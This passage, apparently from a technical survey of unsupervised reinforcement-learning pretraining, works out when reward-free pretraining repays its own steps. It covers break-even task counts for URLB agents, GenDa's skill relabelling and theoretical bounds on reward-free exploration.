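| DreamerV2, altered physics | 2 million frames | 100,000 frames | Agents with 10 or 20 times the task data | Equal in some settings only |
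| FB-MEBE, real four-legged robot | Reward-free exploration | None | None | Works on the robot, saving not measured |

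## The total cost: when pretraining repays its own steps

Savings in task-reward steps don't count the steps spent on pretraining. A URLB agent pretrains for 2 million steps and fine-tunes for 100,000, so this leaves out about 95% of its experience. Laskin and colleagues justify the omission by assuming that agents have "unlimited reward-free environment interactions". Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what makes steps hard to collect.

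In a simulator, reward-free steps take no less computation than other steps. The program has to calculate the robot's next position either way, and the task reward is usually a short formula, based for example on forward speed. An intrinsic reward can take more computation than that. Disagreement runs five forward models to calculate its reward. Even if all simulated steps take little computation, this doesn't favor pretraining, because the task steps it saves also take little.

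On a physical robot, 2 million steps take more than a day, with or without a reward. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, give the cost of real-world interaction as a reason to make pretraining more efficient. Exploration can also do damage, because a curiosity reward does not discourage a robot from falling down the stairs. Laskin and colleagues warn that unsupervised robots could harm themselves or their surroundings as they become more capable.

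Counting only task steps makes the most sense when a person has to supply the reward. A robot can explore overnight in an empty room, but someone has to watch and judge each attempt at the task, so every task step takes up that person's time. Pretraining can then be worthwhile even if it increases the total number of steps.

Other papers separate the two phases in the same way. Yarats and colleagues describe ProtoRL as first exploring freely, then solving a task with as few interactions as possible. Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, ask that the number of task steps, $N$, be much smaller than the number of pretraining steps, $M$. This condition includes both numbers, but a method could also meet it by pretraining for longer.

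### The break-even number of tasks

Suppose $n$ tasks share one pretraining run of $P$ steps. To reach a chosen score on each task, an agent needs $N_{\text{scratch}}$ steps from scratch or $N_{\text{fine}}$ steps after pretraining. The totals are $n N_{\text{scratch}}$ and $P + n N_{\text{fine}}$, so pretraining reduces the total when

$$n > \frac{P}{N_{\text{scratch}}-N_{\text{fine}}}$$

If the saving differs between tasks, the savings must add up to more than $P$ for pretraining to repay its steps. When pretraining hurts on a task, as DIAYN did for DDPG on the Jaco arm, that task counts as a negative saving.

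The next table uses URLB's budgets of 2 million pretraining steps and 100,000 fine-tuning steps. It compares the total number of steps with the number used by two learners trained from scratch, one needing 2 million steps per task and the other 300,000.

| Tasks | With pretraining | From scratch, 2 million each | From scratch, 300,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | 2 million | 0.3 million |
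| 2 | 2.2 million | 4 million | 0.6 million |
| 4 | 2.4 million | 8 million | 1.2 million |
| 10 | 3 million | 20 million | 3 million |
| 11 | 3.1 million | 22 million | 3.3 million |

Against the slower learner, the formula gives 2 million divided by 1.9 million, or 1.05, so pretraining saves steps overall from the second task onward. This favourable case, like EUCLID's claim of "20 times" less data, assumes that the reference agent needed its whole budget of steps.

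Against the faster learner, the totals are equal at ten tasks (2 million divided by 200,000), and pretraining is ahead from the eleventh. The figure of 300,000 is an assumption. If it were right, the pretrained agent would take twice as many steps in total as the agent trained from scratch over URLB's four tasks per body. Pretraining would save steps overall on four tasks only if training from scratch took more than 600,000 steps per task.

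Yuan and colleagues' TD-MPC agent, trained from scratch, averaged 101.4% on Walker after 100,000 steps. At the scores it reached, pretraining cannot save more than 100,000 steps per task, even if the pretrained agent needs no fine-tuning. Offsetting 2 million pretraining steps would therefore take at least 20 Walker tasks.

On Quadruped, EUCLID's score after 100,000 steps was well above TD-MPC's, so the saving could be much larger. If TD-MPC needs 200,000 steps to catch up, pretraining again breaks even at 20 tasks. If it needs 1 million, pretraining saves steps overall from the third task on. Without the learning curve, we can't tell whether pretraining is a good use of 2 million steps.

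Yuan and colleagues also tested EUCLID on three simulated humanoid tasks, with 150,000 fine-tuning steps on each. EUCLID improved steadily on all three, while TD-MPC from scratch made only some early progress. Across the three tasks, pretraining would save more steps than it used if TD-MPC needed more than about 817,000 steps on each to match EUCLID. That is plausible for a body so difficult to control, but the comparison ended too early to confirm it.

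Pretraining is less likely to reduce the total number of steps in Atari games because each game normally has only one score to learn. Liu and Abbeel's APT agent used 250 million pretraining steps and did no better overall than SPR. Reusing the pretraining for a realistic number of different rewards within one game would not save that many steps.

The number of tasks needed to break even also depends on the target score. In the invented example of a task scored from 0 to 100, 2 million steps of pretraining would break even after 25 tasks at a target of 30 and after 14 at a target of 60. Pretraining would never break even at a target of 90, where it saved no steps.

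### Different prices for different steps

The formula so far gives every step the same price. If a reward-free step costs $c_{\text{free}}$ and a task step costs $c_{\text{task}}$, the condition becomes

$$n > \frac{c_{\text{free}}\,P}{c_{\text{task}}\,(N_{\text{scratch}}-N_{\text{fine}})}$$

If a person has to score the robot's behaviour, making a task step 20 times as expensive as a reward-free one, the break-even number of tasks in the 300,000-step case falls from 10 to 0.5, so pretraining recovers its cost on the first task. URLB's convention in effect sets $c_{\text{free}}$ to zero, which makes any saving worthwhile however long the pretraining.

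None of these papers reports what an hour of robot time or human scoring costs. Users can put their local prices into the formula, but $N_{\text{scratch}}$ is usually more uncertain than those prices.

### Counting revised rewards

A reward function that turns out to be wrong adds another training run. If a designer revises each reward twice, four tasks take 12 runs. In the 300,000-step case, pretraining reduces the total for those runs from 3.6 million steps to 3.2 million. If all four rewards had been right the first time, pretraining would have raised the total from 1.2 million to 2.4 million.

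Counting a revision as a full task assumes that the alternative is to start again from random weights. For a small correction, the designer could instead continue training the existing agent. If that takes 150,000 steps and fine-tuning the pretrained agent takes 100,000, pretraining saves only 50,000 steps per revision, so it would save as many steps as it used only after 40 revisions. An off-policy learner could also reuse its old experience.

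A pretrained snapshot is more useful when the agent has learned something from the faulty reward that is hard to undo. For example, an agent rewarded for forward speed might have learned to throw itself forwards and slide. The snapshot from before task training doesn't contain that habit, though it may contain other unhelpful ones.

### Shortening the pretraining phase

The break-even number is proportional to $P$, so shorter pretraining can reduce it. On Walker, DDPG scored higher after 100,000 steps of Disagreement pretraining than after 2 million. If the short phase saved 200,000 steps per task, it would save more steps than it used on the first task alone. On Quadruped, however, the short phase raised the score by only about 4 points, and shortening pretraining doesn't help much if the agent learns little from it.

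Park and colleagues try to learn more from each pretraining step with GenDa, which addresses a problem that arises when skill methods reuse old experience. As in U2O, the agent learns an encoding $\phi$ of the states and is rewarded for how far each step moves the encoded state in the direction of its skill vector $w$.

The replay buffer stores each trajectory with the skill vector $w$ the agent was following. But the encoding keeps changing during training. A trajectory that went in the direction of $w$ under an earlier encoding may go in a different direction under a later one, which makes the stored pair a misleading example. Park and colleagues call this semantic drift.

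GenDa gives the old trajectory a new skill vector, pointing from its first state to its last in the current encoding:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)}{\lVert\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\rVert}$$

Suppose the agent was following $w=(1,0)$, but its trajectory runs from $(0,0)$ to $(3,4)$. The new vector is $(0.6,0.8)$. A step of $(0.3,0.4)$ earns a reward of 0.3 with the old vector and 0.5 with the new one, so a trajectory that was a poor example of the old skill becomes a good example of the new one.

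With relabelling, the encoding could make every trajectory point the same way and still give high rewards, so GenDa adds a loss that spreads the directions out. When GenDa trains the policy, it also mixes the new vectors with directions taken from shorter segments and with some of the original vectors.

Park and colleagues report that GenDa matches earlier methods with a fifth of the environment interactions. They tested it on a simulated humanoid after 2 million and 10 million pretraining steps. For each task, a high-level controller learned to choose among the frozen pretrained skills. The table shows the share of successful attempts and includes METRA, the skill method GenDa builds on.

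| Task | METRA | GenDa, 2 million steps | GenDa, 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed start, random goal | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Random start, random goal | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Easier maze | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Harder maze | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

With 2 million pretraining steps, GenDa beats METRA on all four tasks. But in the harder maze it succeeds only about a third as often as with 10 million, though results vary widely across the four seeds. Pretraining for a fifth as many steps therefore doesn't necessarily mean recovering them in a fifth as many tasks. If the longer pretraining saved 500,000 steps per task, recovering its 10 million steps would take 20 tasks. Recovering 2 million would take four tasks if the shorter pretraining saved as much per task, but ten if it saved only 200,000.

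METRA and both GenDa agents are pretrained, so the table doesn't measure the saving over training from scratch. The number of task steps is also unclear. The controllers trained for 20,000 "interaction steps" and chose a new skill every 25 environment steps. If an interaction step means one choice by the controller, they trained for 500,000 environment steps.

GenDa also saves steps by doing more computation. It stays stable when it updates its networks more often per environment step, while the earlier methods become unstable. This is worthwhile on a slow robot, but in a fast simulator the extra updates may take longer than the steps they replace.

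If an agent can pretrain on recordings already made for another purpose, as in SUPE (Wilcoxson et al.), $P$ is zero for the new project.

### Exploring enough for any reward

Jin and colleagues analyze how much an agent must explore without a reward before it can calculate a good policy for any reward function, using only the data it recorded. Their environment has $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is good if its expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

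Jin and colleagues count exploration steps and allow no task steps, so $N_{\text{fine}}$ is zero in the break-even formula. URLB counts only task steps.

Their algorithm works as follows.

1. For each state and each moment in the episode, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being in that state at that moment and 0 otherwise. It uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
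2. It repeatedly picks one of these policies at random and records an episode.
3. It counts how often each action led from each state to each possible next state. These counts form a model of the environment.
4. When a reward function arrives, it plans in the model.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can ignore them. If no policy reaches a state more than once in a million episodes on average, rewards collected from that state onward can add at most $H/1{,}000{,}000$ to the expected return.

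Ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller terms, Jin and colleagues proved that this algorithm needs at most $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes, and that every algorithm with the same guarantee needs at least $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$. Learning one reward known from the start takes about $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Preparing for every reward therefore needs at least $S$ times as many episodes, so doubling the number of states doubles the episodes needed for one known reward but quadruples those needed for all rewards.

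The extra factor comes from how much the agent has to learn about each action. Suppose an action can lead to any of 1,000 cells. If the agent knows in advance that only the cells in the left half carry a reward of 1, it needs to estimate only one number, the probability of landing in that half. If any pattern of rewards might come later, it has to estimate the probabilities of all 1,000 cells. The proof of the lower bound uses many such states, with rewards that force the agent to learn the probabilities in each one accurately.

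For separate tasks, the lower bound implies a break-even number of about

$$\frac{H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2}{H^2SA/\epsilon^2}=S$$

In a maze with 109 states, pretraining would need to serve roughly 109 tasks to save as many steps as it used, even with the best possible exploration algorithm. The true number could be several times larger or smaller because the bounds leave out constants. Using the upper bound for Jin and colleagues' own algorithm multiplies the number by $H^3$, which is 1,000 for episodes of ten steps.

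Later algorithms reduce that second factor. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the original algorithm is wasteful for long episodes because it learns to reach one state at a time. The algorithm in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) instead explores where it would most reduce errors in estimated returns, for any policy and any reward. The dependence on $S^2$ remains, as the lower bound requires.

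### Exploring for a limited number of tasks

In practice, a robot is trained on only some of the possible rewards, and Jin and colleagues left open whether a smaller set of rewards, fixed in advance, would need less exploration. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar problem with $n$ tasks and found that the amount of exploration needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

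Their algorithm, UCBZERO, keeps a table with a value for every state, action and moment in the episode. All values start high. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest value, then updates that value using the value of the next state plus a bonus. After $t$ visits the bonus is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{H^3(\log n+\iota)}{t}}$$

where $\iota$ is another logarithmic term. Four times as many visits halve the bonus. Since there is no reward, a high value only indicates that an action leads towards places the agent hasn't explored enough. For each task, the algorithm later goes through the same record with that task's rewards filled in.

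| Problem | Enough episodes | Minimum for any algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| One known task | $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ | $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| $n$ tasks, rewards observed on recorded steps | $\log(n)\,H^5SA/\epsilon^2$ | $\log(n)\,H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| Any number of known reward functions | $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$ | $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ |

Going from 4 tasks to 400 multiplies the steps needed for separate training by 100, but multiplies $\log n$ by only 4.3. The user has to choose $n$ before exploration begins because it appears in the bonus. Overestimating $n$ has little effect, since planning for 1,000 tasks instead of 10 adds only 4.6 to $\log n$. This suits a designer who expects to revise a reward but doesn't know how often.

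Zhang and colleagues compare UCBZERO with UCB-H, the same kind of algorithm trained on one task with its reward. For a moderate number of tasks, their bounds have the same leading terms, although UCB-H learns only one task. By this comparison, reward-free exploration saves steps overall from about the second task.

However, the best single-task algorithm needs only $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$ episodes, fewer than UCB-H. If UCBZERO needs as many episodes as its upper bound allows, it uses fewer in total than that algorithm only when the number of tasks $n$ exceeds $H^3\log n$, or about 9,000 tasks for episodes of ten steps. As with DDPG and TD-MPC, the answer depends heavily on which learner is the baseline. Better algorithms or tighter proofs may also close part of the gap.

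In Zhang and colleagues' problem, the agent sees only sampled rewards, which may be noisy. With unlimited tasks, some samples would always be misleading by chance, so no finite amount of exploration would be enough. Jin and colleagues avoid this by giving the agent the exact reward function. Their guarantee also holds when someone chooses each new reward function after seeing the results of the last, as happens in trial and error.

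### Skills as a starting point

These algorithms save their data for later tasks, while DIAYN and similar methods save a set of skills. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, asked when skills that maximize mutual information are the best possible preparation for an unknown reward.

They describe a policy by $\rho(s)$, the share of its time it spends in each state, with later steps counting for less. The cost of adapting from a starting distribution $\rho$ to a reward $r$ is

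$$\min_{\rho^*}\Big[\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r]+D_{\text{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\Big]$$

Here $\rho^*$ is the distribution after adaptation and $\rho^+$ is the best one for the task. The difference between their expected rewards is the reward the adapted policy still misses. The last term measures how far adaptation has moved the policy from its starting point. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that, for the worst possible reward, this cost is lowest when the agent starts from the average state distribution of the skills.

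An example with two rooms shows why. If an agent starts by dividing its time equally between them, the penalty for moving entirely into either room is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If it starts with 90% of its time in the left room, the penalty is 0.11 for moving entirely to the left and 2.30 for moving entirely to the right. The equal split has the better worst case if a reward large enough to justify moving could appear in either room. But if nine out of ten tasks are in the left room, the average penalty for the uneven start is 0.33, less than half that for the equal split.

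The theorem therefore has little relevance to tasks that resemble one another. For example, all of URLB's Quadruped tasks require the robot to be upright, so an agent that begins with a strong tendency to stand could learn them faster than one prepared equally for standing and for lying on its back.

The best starting point is the skills' average distribution, not the best single skill. The agent gets this average by picking a skill at random each time it begins, using the probabilities learned in pretraining. URLB's agents instead pick one skill and fine-tune it. Eysenbach and colleagues show that, under a technical condition, maximizing mutual information in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions produces at most $S$ distinct skills, while up to $A^S$ policies could be optimal for some reward. With ten states and four actions, there are at most 10 skills for up to 1,048,576 policies.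 Each learned skill is optimal for some reward, but this is weak evidence that it is useful, since even a frozen pose is optimal if the reward is for holding that pose.

The adaptation cost can't be converted into environment steps because it corresponds to a single exact update of the distribution of visited states. A real agent can't make that update. It changes its network weights and has to gather data to learn how each change affects the states it visits. Eysenbach and colleagues call the procedure idealized and somewhat unrealistic.

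Chandrasekar and Machado derive a limit for another kind of stored knowledge. Their agent represents rewards with $k$ features that vary smoothly over the environment. The error in the optimal value is at most

$$\frac{\lVert r\rVert_G}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{\lambda_{k+1}}}$$

where $\lVert r\rVert_G$ measures how sharply the reward changes between neighbouring states and $\lambda_{k+1}$ grows as the agent keeps more features. A reward that rises gradually towards a door is easier to represent than one confined to a single cell. For rewards that the features can't represent, the agent trains an additional policy to combine its behaviours, which takes more task steps. Tasks that share a pretraining run may therefore contribute very different amounts towards repaying it.

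### Why the bounds don't predict URLB's results

The bounds for Jin and colleagues' algorithm and UCBZERO require a table of states, but a robot's joint angles and velocities are continuous. Each observation of Park and colleagues' humanoid contains 70 numbers, and splitting each number into just "high" and "low" would give $2^{70}$ states, or more than a billion trillion. With that many states, the bounds are useless as estimates of training time.

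Neural networks avoid this by generalizing from one state to similar ones, so learning can take far fewer steps than the bounds suggest. Theoretical results exist for a simple form of generalization, in which the environment's behaviour is linear in a set of $d$ features. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) studies this case, and *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* cites a bound of order $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$, which does not depend on the number of states. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL in Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) concludes that leaving out the reward makes learning no harder in such environments, so it need not add the factor of $S$. But a URLB agent that learns from pixels has to discover its features while exploring, and the environment may not be linear in them.

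UCBZERO keeps its full record of exploration and replays it for every task, whereas URLB discards the record and keeps the networks. Theory supports keeping the record, as does Khapun and Rosenbaum's finding that recorded exploration is more useful than a pretrained policy.

Theoretical and experimental results also agree that many tasks can reuse the same exploration, and that preparing for every task can waste steps when the designer needs only a few related behaviours. They differ most clearly on longer pretraining. In the tabular theory, more exploration makes the estimates more accurate and improves the guarantee. In URLB, half of the curves for longer pretraining stayed flat or fell. The proofs have no equivalent of an actor that forgets its earlier movements or a critic trained to predict the wrong reward.
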